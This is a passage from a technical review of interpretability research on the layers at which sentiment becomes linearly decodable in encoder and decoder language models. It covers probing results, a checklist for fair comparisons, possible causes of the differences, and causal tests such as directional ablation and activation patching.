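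The larger obstacle for sentiment is that the labels are valence ratings of individual words. "Good" has the same rating in every sentence, and averaging over 50 sentences removes most of what any one of them adds. Word valence could become decodable at one depth and the negative sentiment of "A good film? Hardly" at quite another. This study therefore gives good evidence that affective word properties become decodable after word frequency in both encoders and decoders, but it doesn't show where the polarity of a text becomes decodable in either.

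### Word identity fades in both families

Some patterns seem to hold in both encoders and decoders. Li and Subramani (2026), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models in six languages for a token's dictionary form (*walk* for "walked") and its inflection, such as tense or number. Inflection stayed linearly decodable throughout the models, while the dictionary form was prominent in early layers and weakened with depth.

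Li and Subramani's 2025 version covers three encoders, 21 decoders and one encoder-decoder. A linear probe identified the word with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the first layers. Accuracy then fell, most steeply in DeBERTa-v3 Large (from 0.9 to 0.3) and least in Pythia-6.9B. Accuracy for inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at every layer in English. Word accuracy fell less with a small neural network than with the linear probe, and the difference was largest in GPT-2, BERT and Qwen2.5, which include both encoders and decoders. The upper layers evidently still hold much of the information about word identity in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

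The two tasks differ in difficulty because one has thousands of possible answers and the other has a small set of grammatical categories. This may explain some of the difference between the curves.

The result means that sentiment probes can rely less on recognising individual words, such as "superb" and "dull", in the upper layers of both encoders and decoders. Word polarity could still be linearly decodable there, as inflection is. In Slack and colleagues' experiment, the decoding score for a word's own sentiment fell by only 4.5 points between layers 1 and 12 of BERT-base, which looks more like the pattern for inflection than the one for word identity.

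### Two comparisons at the level of sentences

In an earlier study, *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) compared encoders and decoders on whole sentences. At each layer, they trained a linear projection to make distances between sentence vectors match human ratings of sentence similarity. The best correlations for the encoders were 0.77 for RoBERTa Large, 0.74 for ELECTRA Large and 0.71 for BERT Large, compared with 0.56 to 0.58 for the decoders GPT-2 Large, Llama 7B and OPT 30B.

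But Nikolaev and Padó averaged all tokens in the encoders and used only the last token in the decoders, so their comparison changed both the readout and the model family. (The caption of their decoder table refers to averaged tokens, which contradicts their description of the method.) The task also matters. When they tested whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, scoring pairs by cosine similarity, the decoders did better on all three datasets.

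Their results also give reasons to doubt that encoders and decoders are the right groups to compare. BERT and RoBERTa did best in layers near the output, whereas ELECTRA, also an encoder, did best at layers 8 to 10 of 24 and then declined. Llama models of different sizes resembled one another more than they resembled OPT models of similar size. The smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, scored higher on similarity than all the larger ones and nearly matched T5's encoder.

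In contrast to Tikhomirova and Wulff's study, *Reading Between the Layers* compares encoders and decoders of similar size, but on different tasks. Its decoders range from Pythia-70M to Qwen2.5-0.5B. It reports a median peak depth of 0.54 for decoders and 0.73 for encoders. The decoder runs all use multiple-choice questions about science or everyday situations, where the probe has to find the right answer, whereas the encoder runs also cover classification and sentence comparison. The paper leaves decoders out of these other tasks on the grounds that left-to-right attention rules out symmetric encoding of sentence pairs, but they could still have been tested on single SST-2 sentences.

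The encoder median also depends on the readout. About half of the encoder runs use the CLS token, and these tend to peak late. If only the mean-pooled classification runs were counted, the encoders would come out earlier than the decoders, because most of those runs peak in the first third of the model. Neither order changes where sentiment becomes readable in a decoder.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

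1. Use the same texts, labels and train-test split for every model, and include reversals that come late in the text. Add no question about sentiment to the prompt, or add the same one everywhere.
2. Match training data, parameters and number of layers. BERT Base and GPT-2 Small come close by accident, with 12 layers each, 110 and 124 million parameters, and roughly 13 and 8 billion tokens of text by Li and Subramani's estimate. Models trained as pairs are better. If no match exists, choose sizes that overlap, so that size also varies within each family.
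3. Run mean and last-token pooling on every model, and add the CLS token for encoders. Attribute a difference to the family only if it appears under the same rule in both.
4. Check the tokens that each model actually receives, especially at the start of the text.
5. Give the probes equal room to overfit. Project the longer vectors down to the length of the shorter ones, and extend the range of penalties until widening it no longer changes the scores.
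6. Plot the raw score and the control score at every layer, next to the lexical baseline. If subtracting the control moves the peak, report both peaks.
7. Put a bootstrap interval on each peak and on the difference in relative depth between them, using the same resampled texts for both models. A 12-layer model can only place a peak to the nearest 0.08, so a smaller difference has little meaning.
8. Count models as well as texts. Thousands of reviews can show that BERT and GPT-2 differ, but a claim about encoders and decoders needs several independent models of each kind. Suppose every encoder peaks later than every decoder. With three of each, that happens by chance in one direction or the other in 2 of 20 equally likely arrangements, or 10%. With four of each it is 2 of 70, or 3%, so four per family is the minimum for a two-sided permutation test at the 5% level. BGE-M3 and Jina-v3 would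 count as one.

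## What may cause the differences

Encoder and decoder profiles could differ because of the models' attention masks, training objectives, size, depth, or training after pretraining. Each of these would change the sentiment profile differently, so experiments can partly separate them.

### The attention mask

The attention mask determines which positions a token can attend to. A decoder's causal mask blocks all later tokens, so it should matter most for mean pooling on texts such as "Good it was not", where later words change the sentiment. It should matter least for the last token, which can attend to the whole text in both encoders and decoders. The mask alone is therefore no strong reason to expect last-token sentiment to be most decodable at a different depth in decoders than in encoders.

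Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, changed the mask and nothing else. They took Gemma 2, a decoder pretrained with a causal mask, and fine-tuned it either with that mask or with every token free to attend to the whole text. They call the adapted model Gemma Encoder. These are its accuracies on SST-2 and on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another:

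| Model and pooling | SST-2, causal | SST-2, full attention | RTE, causal | RTE, full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, mean | 96.2% | 97.0% | 61.0% | 87.3% |
| 2B, last token | 96.3% | 97.4% | 86.6% | 88.8% |
| 9B, mean | 96.3% | 96.5% | 73.6% | 88.8% |
| 9B, last token | 96.5% | 96.7% | 91.7% | 94.2% |

With full attention, the 2B model classifies 7 to 10 more of the 872 SST-2 sentences correctly, and the 9B model about 2 more. On RTE with mean pooling, full attention gains the 2B model 26 points and the 9B model 15. Under a causal mask, the states for the first sentence of an RTE pair don't depend on the second sentence, so much of the mean cannot reflect how the two relate. The mask matters less on SST-2 because individual words often reveal a sentence's polarity.

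The experiment isolates the effect of the attention mask but reports only final accuracy, so it doesn't show at which layer sentiment becomes linearly decodable. Fine-tuning also updates the whole network, so the model may learn to compensate for a mask that would lower a probe's accuracy on frozen states.

### Masked models rebuild their words

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) compared training objectives in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained a 6-layer transformer separately to predict the next token, restore masked tokens or translate, each time starting from the same weights and using the same English sentences. For translation, they examined only the encoder, which reads the English sentence.

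They wanted to know how much a hidden state reveals about its own token. At each layer they collected states from 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters, and estimated the mutual information between cluster and token:

- In the causal model, information about the current token falls from layer to layer, while information about the next token rises.
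- In the masked model, information about the current token falls at first, as the state takes in context, and then recovers in the top two layers.
- In the translation encoder, it falls much less and does not recover.

A second test gave curves of the same shape. Voita and colleagues took 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words, mixed them with 9,000 occurrences of similar words, and checked how often a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word.

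The masked model and the translation encoder both attend to the whole sentence, so the attention mask can't explain why only the masked model recovers its words. The training objective is the likely reason, although the translation model also learned from sentences in a second language. The causal and masked models differ in both attention mask and objective, so comparing them, which is the closest match to comparing GPT-2 with BERT, can't separate the two effects.

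Both tests detect only the most prominent differences between states, as does Xue and colleagues' clustering of RoBERTa, so a linear probe might still identify words that the tests miss.

### An inference about sentiment in the last layers

Voita and colleagues did not test sentiment, so its behaviour near the output has to be inferred from what each objective requires.

Other positions can draw on a hidden state only through the attention of a later layer. After the last layer no attention remains, so the state affects only the model's prediction at that position. In a typical decoder, this prediction depends linearly on the final normalised state $\tilde h$. For any two candidate next tokens $a$ and $b$,

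$$\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}=(u_a-u_b)\cdot\tilde h$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the output vectors of the two tokens. If praise so far makes "wonderful" a likelier next word than "dreadful", and blame does the opposite, the direction $u_a-u_b$ must separate the two kinds of text. But after a review's closing full stop, the next token is more likely to be "The", "I" or an end marker, and their odds may hardly depend on the verdict.

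Causal training therefore does little to keep sentiment decodable in the last layer at the final full stop. Last-token accuracy should level off or fall near the output, unless the prompt makes the next token an answer such as "positive". This exception would fit the late emotion peaks that Maheswaran and Desarkar found with a one-sentence question, though their longer request produced no such peak.

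A masked language model is trained to predict the original token at a position from its final state there. BERT's training selects 15% of the tokens for prediction and leaves a tenth of those unchanged, so the model also learns to reproduce visible words. If the final states mostly identify words, their mean resembles a count of how often each word appears, and a mean-pooled probe should fall back towards the lexical baseline. RoBERTa's mean-pooled probe lost about half of its gain in the upper layers, which is consistent with this. The model doesn't have to predict a word at the CLS position, which may help explain why CLS profiles tend to peak late.

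Other results fit less well. Slack and colleagues predicted a sentence's sentiment from single word vectors in BERT and did best at layer 12, where rebuilding should have crowded it out. A word's own sentiment was also harder to read there than at layer 1. In RoBERTa, adding the layer-0 vector removed much of the late decline for parts of speech, as if the top layers still lacked the word's identity in linear form. (BERT and RoBERTa apply one more nonlinear step before predicting a token, so the identity may become linear only after layer 12.)

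### A dip in the middle of causal models

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, propose that causal training compresses a text in the middle layers. They take the matrix $Z$ of a text's token vectors at one layer, compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$, and calculate the entropy

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_k\lambda_k}$$

The entropy is 0 if all the vectors lie along one line, and $\log T$ if $T$ vectors of equal length are at right angles to one another. It dips sharply in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, a causal decoder, but stays high throughout BERT-base.

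Skean and colleagues also scored every layer on 32 text-embedding tasks. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer scored higher than the final one, by 2 to 16 points on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that the middle layers do well because they discard noise and keep useful information. Only three of the tasks involve sentiment or emotion, and the published curves average over all 32.

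Skean and colleagues' own results show that next-token prediction doesn't fully explain the dip. Mamba, a recurrent model without attention, also learns by predicting the next token, but its curve is fairly flat. The dip also doesn't seem necessary for a good middle layer, since they report that intermediate layers have an advantage in all the architectures they tested, including BERT.

Evidence from image models supports this account better. AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, has both the dip and its best accuracy at intermediate layers. Four other image models, which don't predict patches in sequence, improve up to the last layer. Two of them, BEiT and MAE, learn by restoring masked patches, so masked training does not always produce a late decline.

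The oversized first-token vectors found in many decoders could also produce the dip. If 20 token vectors are all at right angles, and one has norm 1,000 while the others have norm 10, the large vector accounts for 99.8% of the sum of the eigenvalues. The entropy is then 0.02 instead of the maximum of 3.0, even though the other 19 vectors are as spread out as they could be. BERT rescales every vector after each addition, which prevents such extremes. Skean and colleagues found the sharp drop in the running sum but only mild compression in the separate attention and feed-forward outputs, as expected if this explanation is right. Repeating the measurement without the first token would test the explanation.

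In any case, low entropy does not make sentiment hard to decode, because a linear probe needs only one direction that separates the classes.

### Pairs trained on the same text

In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) controlled for model size and training data. They trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, using up to 100 billion tokens of educational web pages in the main runs. All models received the same texts in the same order. They used a causal mask for causal language modeling and full attention for masked language modeling. They then fine-tuned every model with full attention and mean pooling, trying six learning rates and averaging results over five random seeds.

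These accuracies are for masked models trained with 40% of tokens hidden and for their causal counterparts. In MNLI, models classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Parameters | Layers | SST-2, masked | SST-2, causal | MNLI, masked | MNLI, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 million | 12 | 90.4% | 90.0% | 78.7% | 74.6% |
| 610 million | 26 | 91.4% | 91.1% | 82.6% | 75.5% |
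| 1 billion | 28 | 92.9% | 92.5% | 84.4% | 71.9% |

At every size, the masked models classify three or four more of the 872 SST-2 sentences correctly than the causal models do. On MNLI, their lead grows from 4 to almost 13 points. The masking rate affects SST-2 accuracy more than the choice between causal and masked training does. At 210 million parameters, accuracy ranges from 89.8% to 91.6% across masking rates of 20% to 50%.

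The gap between causal and masked models also depends on how long they are trained. After 5,000 steps, or about 12 billion tokens, the 610-million-parameter causal model reached 87.1% on SST-2 and the masked one 82.1%. By 40,000 steps, both were at 90.9%. An encoder and a decoder could therefore differ in sentiment accuracy only because their training stopped at different points.

The study also found that, after fine-tuning, the causal models matched the masked ones on tasks that label individual tokens, such as finding names, and were ahead at 610 million parameters. This contrasts with the suggestion by Voita and colleagues that causal pretraining might be less useful because its states represent neither the current token nor its future context well. Whatever causal training had made less prominent was evidently easy to recover through fine-tuning.

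These scores make it unlikely that a large difference between encoder and decoder profiles arises because models learn much less about sentiment from one kind of training. They don't show at which layer sentiment becomes linearly decodable, because fine-tuning changed the models and nobody scored each layer separately. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues have released their pretrained models, so others can fit layerwise probes to the matched pairs.

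Weller and colleagues' Ettin suite (*Seq vs Seq*, 2025) is another open set of paired encoders and decoders. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues describe its training as much longer, at 2 trillion tokens. They add that Weller and colleagues study switching from masked to causal training and evaluate the models more on generation than on encoder tasks. Such pairs control for size and data, but comparing where sentiment becomes linearly decodable would still require measuring it at each layer.

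### Full attention in decoder-style networks

Diffusion language models combine layers designed for decoders with attention to the whole text. *Steering Without Breaking* probed four of them for the polarity of IMDb reviews, using mean pooling and hiding half the tokens. Layers count from 0, and the numbers in brackets are relative depths:

| Model | Parameters | Layer 0 | First published layer within a point of the peak | Peak | Last layer |
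|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 124 million | 80.9% | 7 (0.67) | 84.7%, layer 8 (0.75) | 84.4% |
| SEDD | 124 million | 81.5% | 10 (0.92) | 83.2%, layer 11 (1.00) | 83.2% |
| Dream | 7 billion | 88.5% | 13 (0.50) | 98.2%, layer 17 (0.64) | 98.0% |
| LLaDA | 8 billion | 86.4% | 20 (0.66) | 98.1%, layer 23 (0.75) | 97.9% |

MDLM and SEDD are the only matched pair. Both use the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on the same web text, but SEDD learns the relative probabilities of alternative tokens instead of filling in masked ones. Only SEDD's profile has the early dip described above. Since the two models have the same attention mask, size and training data, the objective appears to change the profile. However, there is only one trained model of each kind, so differences between training runs could explain some of the contrast.

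The MDLM results also complicate the inference about rebuilding words. Applying the model's output layer to intermediate states recovered more than 80% of the visible tokens from layer 5 on, yet sentiment accuracy kept rising until layer 8 and then stayed nearly flat. At least in this model, word identity can be readable without displacing sentiment.

Dream started from Qwen2.5, a causal decoder, while LLaDA was trained from scratch with a masked objective. The two models also differ in base architecture and training data. Dream's causal training could explain why its decoding accuracy rises earlier, but so could the differences in architecture or data.

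The larger models' probes are suspiciously accurate. They reached 98% with half the tokens hidden, while fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large reached 95.3% on intact IMDb reviews in Di Palma and colleagues' comparison. Each of the 2,000 reviews entered the data three times, with different tokens hidden. If copies of one review fell into both training and test folds, a probe could label the test copy correctly by matching it to the training copy. This is much easier with vectors of 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates than with the small models' 768. The peaks at layers 17 and 23 might then partly reflect where individual reviews are easiest to identify.

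### Size, depth and later training

The number of layers in a model could affect where sentiment becomes linearly decodable in two ways. If computing sentiment takes a fixed number of layers, say eight, it becomes decodable at a relative depth of 0.67 in a 12-layer model and 0.25 in a 32-layer one. If a deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers, the relative depth stays the same.

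In the Llama results, the number of layers needed for 70% accuracy on event descriptions barely changed with model size, while the last-token peaks for SST-2 stayed closer to a fixed proportion of the depth. Both patterns could hold, because the two measures concern different labels and different points on the curve. The difference in total layers alone could therefore make sentiment decodable at a smaller relative depth in a 32-layer decoder than in a 12-layer encoder.

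Larger models have longer vectors, which could also make sentiment easier to decode in the first layers without changing where decodability peaks. Skean and colleagues compared Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters and found a deeper entropy dip in the larger ones, but this is weak evidence about sentiment for the reasons given above.

Later training can move information towards the layer that the new objective uses, as fine-tuning on sentiment labels does. Instruction tuning doesn't necessarily have this effect. In Di Palma and colleagues' one comparison, it made little difference to which layers were best for decoding sentiment.

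General training for embeddings has less predictable effects. Skean and colleagues examined two versions of Llama 3 8B converted with LLM2Vec. Both were less sensitive to typing errors than the original model. Token entropy was higher than the original's in the version with only unsupervised training, but lower in the version with an added supervised phase. Because LLM2Vec changes both the mask and the weights, neither effect can be attributed to the mask from this comparison.

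Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also gave a causal model 22,000 further steps of masked training. This model outperformed an equally trained masked-only model on the average of their three text classification tasks, one of which was SST-2. A model's profile may therefore depend on its earlier training as well as its current mask and objective.

### Which comparisons isolate a cause

| Comparison | Attention mask | Objective | Measurement |
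|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 fine-tuned with and without a causal mask | different in fine-tuning | same | final sentiment accuracy |
| 6-layer masked model and translation encoder | same | different | word identity by layer |
| MDLM and SEDD | same | different | sentiment by layer |
| Causal and masked models of equal size | different in pretraining | different | final sentiment accuracy |
| Pythia and BERT | different | different | entropy by layer |

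Of these comparisons, only MDLM and SEDD provide sentiment profiles with a single cause changed, and neither is a standard encoder or decoder. They give direct but narrow evidence that the training objective can reshape a profile. Next-token prediction may explain the late decline in decoders, and word rebuilding may explain the one in encoders. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, and some of the BERT results count against it. The Gemma experiment suggests that the attention mask has a small effect on short reviews after fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether the mask affects the depth at which sentiment becomes decodable.

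A third kind of model would separate the effect of the attention mask from that of the training objective. Next-token prediction requires a causal mask, but a model with a causal mask can also learn to restore hidden tokens, using only the words to their left. Researchers could train such a model alongside an ordinary causal model and an ordinary masked language model, with the same text, size and number of steps. It would differ from the causal model only in its objective and from the masked language model only in its attention mask.

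The layer profiles should then distinguish the explanations. If reconstructing words makes sentiment less decodable in late layers under mean pooling, both masked language models should show this decline. If the causal mask limits what the mean captures, both causal models should do worse on reviews such as "A good film? Hardly.", even at their best layers.

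## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can read sentiment from a layer even if nothing later in the model depends on it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) gives an example from grammar. The researchers altered information about relative clauses, such as "that the critics loved", in BERT-base's hidden states and measured how often the model preferred the wrong verb form. Although this information was easy to decode at every layer, altering it had the expected effect only in layers 5 to 8 of 12, where it raised the probability of an error by up to 14 percentage points.

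### Removing, adding and swapping a direction

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates, and sentiment lies along the unit vector $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$. A positive review has the state $h=(2,\,1)$ and a negative one $k=(-0.4,\,-2.2)$. Removing the direction, also called directional ablation, subtracts each state's projection onto it:

$$h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

Here $v\cdot h=2$, so the positive review moves to $(2,1)-2\,(0.6,0.8)=(0.8,\,-0.6)$. The negative review, with $v\cdot k=-2$, moves to the same point, so no later layer can distinguish the two from this state. If the model's answers get worse, they depended on something along $v$.

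If the answers stay the same, the researcher may have removed the wrong direction. A probe with weights $(1,\,0)$ also classifies both reviews correctly, since their first coordinates are 2 and −0.4. But removing that direction leaves $(0,\,1)$ and $(0,\,-2.2)$, which are still easy to tell apart.

Setting the projection to zero can also damage a model for reasons unrelated to sentiment. If positive texts usually have a projection of 6 and negative ones 4, later layers don't normally receive a value of zero. Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the projection with its average, 5. Ferrando and colleagues also list replacing it with the value from another text or from a deliberately corrupted input.

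Steering adds a multiple of the direction $v$ to the state $k$, giving $k'=k+c\,v$. With $c=4$, the negative review's state becomes the same as the positive review's. A change in the output shows that the model responds to the direction, though a large $c$ can produce states that no ordinary text would.

Activation patching takes the new value from a real text. The researcher runs one review, saves its hidden states, and inserts some of them while the model processes another. The directional version swaps only the part along $v$:

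$$k'=k-(v\cdot k)\,v+(v\cdot h)\,v$$

The two texts should have the same number of tokens so their positions line up. The usual measure of the effect is the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for two answers, such as "Positive" and "Negative", before it turns the scores into probabilities.

### One direction in GPT-2 and Pythia

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, ran all three tests on the decoders GPT-2 and Pythia. The published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), also reports replications in Gemma, Qwen and StableLM. They filled a template, "I thought this movie was …, I … it. Conclusion: This movie is", with words of praise or blame, and searched for a direction in the residual stream at the adjective. They used five methods:

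- the difference between the mean positive and mean negative state
- the line between two k-means cluster centres, found without labels
- the first principal component, also found without labels
- the weights of a logistic regression, which is the ordinary linear probe
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction until swapping along it changes the model's next word as much as possible

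In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between the directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while their similarity to a random direction was at most 0.02. Tigges and colleagues regard them as noisy estimates of a single direction. But they do not work equally well. The next table shows how often directional patching reversed the preference of Pythia-1.4B, at the best layer for each method. The second column covers 460 pairs of equally long phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), all of which the model had classified correctly.

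| Direction | Template reviews reversed | SST phrases reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| k-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

On real phrases, the probe's direction works less than a third as often as the one DAS fitted to the model's output. In the larger Pythia-2.8B, the two directions have a cosine of 0.86, so a unit vector along one has a component of $\sqrt{1-0.86^2}\approx0.51$ at right angles to the other. Later layers may read sentiment partly from that component. DAS could also have found a direction that changes the output but that the model never uses on ordinary text, a risk that Tigges and colleagues acknowledge. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the DAS direction also works on phrases unlike its training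 template.

The 2023 version also compared layers and found that directions fitted to the template carried over to SST best near the middle of the model. If sentiment were only a property of word embeddings, patching should have worked best in the first or last layer.

For the ablation test, they used Pythia-2.8B and added "Review Sentiment:" after each review. They kept only SST sentences that the model classified correctly and that contained a comma. Accuracy therefore starts at 100% by construction, with chance at 50%. Each row describes a mean ablation in all layers:

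| Removed | Positions | Accuracy | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | every token | 62% | −71% |
| DAS direction | commas only | 82% | −18% |
| entire state | commas only | 81% | −17% |
| random directions | every token | over 99% | under 1% |

Ablating one direction removes 38 of the 50 percentage points of accuracy above chance. On 2,000 IMDb reviews, also selected because the model classified them correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 57%. Both drops are somewhat larger than they would be on all reviews, because the selected sets contain no wrong answers that the ablation could correct. Even so, most of the model's ability to answer correctly evidently depends on this direction.

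Steering gave weaker but consistent evidence. Tigges and colleagues subtracted increasing multiples of the direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small, and its continuations of a positive review became steadily more negative, though they tried this with only one prompt.

### Sentiment gathers at commas and names

Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowers performance by 18 points, even though commas have no polarity of their own. Replacing the entire comma state with an average lowers it by about as much, so nearly all the information the model uses from commas for this task seems to lie along that direction. Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif, in which attention first collects sentiment at punctuation marks, names and certain nouns, and later layers read it from there.

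Researchers tested this with short stories that say whether Jack loves or hates parties and end with "Jack feels very". They swapped the vectors that attention copies from chosen positions, while keeping the attention weights fixed so the model could not compensate by attending elsewhere. Swapping at the phrases themselves reduced the logit difference by 38%, and swapping at commas and full stops reduced it by 37%. Swapping everywhere reduced it by 75%, the sum of the two.

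Punctuation matters more as the distance between the phrases and the question grows. With no irrelevant text between them, swapping at full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping at the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

In GPT-2 small, they traced the template task to nine attention heads. Two heads in layer 7 (the eighth of 12) write sentiment to the word "movie" in the conclusion, and later heads read it from that word and from the original adjective and verb.

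This affects the choice of pooling rule. A mean over content words discards punctuation positions that the model relies on. When a review ends in a full stop, last-token pooling uses one of the positions where the model collects sentiment, which may help explain why it competes with mean pooling in decoders despite using a single position. But not every such position reflects the review's final sentiment. In "A good film? Hardly.", the question mark comes before the reversal.

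Which layer matters depends on the token's position. The adjective carries polarity from the embeddings on, a comma carries it only after attention has copied it there, and the final token may receive it only after the comma does. Averaging over tokens mixes these stages into one curve. Separate curves for adjectives, punctuation and the last token would show each stage, and ablating each group layer by layer would show after which layer the model no longer depends on it.

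### Early words and late context in GPT-2

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) patched the 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2 (numbered 0 to 11) one at a time and judged success with a linear probe on the last layer. The probe classified 95% of held-out texts correctly.

To test single words, Hatua replaced the state at a positive word with the state at its negative counterpart in a matching sentence. The effect was strongest in layers 0 to 3, with a peak at layer 0. In these layers, it varied little with the rest of the sentence. Later layers may still depend on word polarity, because replacing the state at the word doesn't remove any polarity information that attention has already copied to other positions.

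To test the effects of context, Hatua used 8,000 pairs of sentences that differ in negation, sarcasm, intensifiers, subject area and similar features. Hatua rejected the hypotheses that the effects would peak in the middle layers (4 to 8), that different features would have different layer patterns, and that the effects would spread evenly over the network. Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%. The effects of simple negation and sarcasm both peaked at layer 11.

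I would put limited weight on the late-layer result, for reasons beyond its being one author's study of one small model:

- GPT-2's own output never enters the measurement. The experiment shows which changes reach a probe on the last layer, not whether GPT-2 uses sentiment to predict anything.
- Plain word swaps, such as "abysmal" for "incredible", also peaked at layer 11 in the second experiment. A late peak therefore can't be a sign of contextual processing in particular.
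- Adding "not" changes the number of tokens, and the paper doesn't explain how it aligned the two sentences or which activations it replaced. Replacing the whole residual stream at every position would have the same effect at any layer, because everything afterwards would follow the other text.
- Some of the results contradict one another. The data section describes 14 features and the results 15, apparently because one feature appears among both the early and the late peaks. The paper also gives layers 9 to 11 as the top three for 13 of the 15, although seven supposedly peak in layers 0 to 2.

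Hatua's results are evidence against a peak in the middle layers, but these layers still contribute substantially. Their 39% is almost 10% per layer, compared with 11.5% per layer for the last four.

Together with the experiments by Tigges and colleagues, this gives several measurements of depth in the same 12-layer model:

| What happens in GPT-2 small | Relative depth |
|---|---|
| Adjectives form positive and negative clusters | from 0 |
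| Patching at a sentiment word has most effect | 0.08 to 0.33 |
| The reading at a negated word, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it", changes sign | between 0.08 and 0.83 |
| Two heads write sentiment to "movie" | 0.67 |
| Patching context has most effect on the final probe | 0.75 to 1.00 |

The third row comes from 27 sentences in which Tigges and colleagues compared the first and tenth layers. Depending on the method, between 78% and 100% of the readings changed sign. This supports the general order of word polarity first and context later, but it only places the revision somewhere between those two layers. The heads in layer 7 fall within Hatua's middle layers.

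The last-token probes on Llama did best between 0.38 and 0.56 of relative depth, earlier than Hatua's context effects peak. The Llama figures come from larger models and ordinary reviews, so the gap may not be a real delay between when sentiment becomes decodable and when the model uses it. To find out, researchers would need to probe and patch the same model on the same sentences.

### What lies outside the shared direction

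In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked whether one direction is enough to represent sentiment. They had GPT-4o write texts about 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones (such as formal and casual) and for four audiences (such as specialists and children). For every event and style, they took the states of Llama, Mistral and Gemma on the positive text and subtracted the same model's state on the negative text. They used the average difference as the shared sentiment direction.

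On new events, the average difference for tone or audience texts had a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975 with that direction. But in a single pair, the direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the difference's squared length, so removing it left 83% to 91% of the length. Both results can hold because averaging cancels what is specific to each pair.

In all three models, the remainder predicted the tone or audience better than it did with shuffled labels. When Du and colleagues erased the part associated with tone or audience, their measures of this structure fell to between 46% and 64% of their original values, while erasing random directions barely changed them. Because they worked on stored vectors, the test shows how the information is arranged but not whether a model uses it.

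A behavioural test steered Llama's tone while it wrote. A model judged the steered text a better match for the target tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 150 of 152 outputs kept the requested polarity. Because the steering vector was the difference between tones averaged over both positive and negative texts, this result shows that tone can change independently of sentiment. It does not show that the way tone alters the sentiment difference affects the output. The added vector was also large. With 4,096 coordinates and the chosen strength, it was $50/\sqrt{4096}\approx78\%$ as long as the hidden state.

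Two texts with different outcomes also differ in wording, and those differences make the remainder longer without adding polarity. A large remainder therefore doesn't mean that most of the sentiment lies outside the shared direction. Fitting a new polarity probe after removing the shared direction would show how much sentiment is left.

### Emotion subspaces and the size of the control

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) found that emotion and sentiment overlap in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. The team computed directions for eight emotions from labelled Reddit comments. The resulting seven-dimensional subspace contained 41% to 67% of the squared length of the sentiment direction, whereas random subspaces of the same size contained about 1% or less. Probes given only the eight emotion scores classified the polarity of tweets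 with 88.7% and 90.7% accuracy, about 3 points below probes on the full state.

Removing the whole emotion subspace reduced accuracy on tweets by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger. Removing a random subspace reduced it by only 0.8 and 0.5 points, but it also changed much less of the states' squared length, 0.77% and 0.35%, compared with 4.66% and 8.10% for the emotion subspace.

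Khan and colleagues therefore scaled the emotion removal down until it made as large a change as random removal. On tweets, it then lowered performance by 2.4 and 1.1 points more than random removal did. On SST-2, the extra loss was 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

I think this correction makes the test too weak. The size of the change grows with the square of the fraction removed, so matching the random control means removing only about $\sqrt{0.77/4.66}\approx40\%$ of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger. Later layers can still read the rest, since its sign is unchanged. A fairer test would compare removing the entire emotion subspace with removing another entire subspace that accounts for as much of the states' length, such as one for topic. Khan and colleagues also suggest controls derived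 from real data.

The same problem affects Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*. Radwan averaged the states of about 50 short narratives for each of nine emotion categories (one of them neutral), took the first principal component of the averages, and removed it at every layer and token:

| Model | SST-2 accuracy before | After removal | Average change for three random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
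| Llama 3 8B | 88.0% | 82.5% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | −0.1 points |

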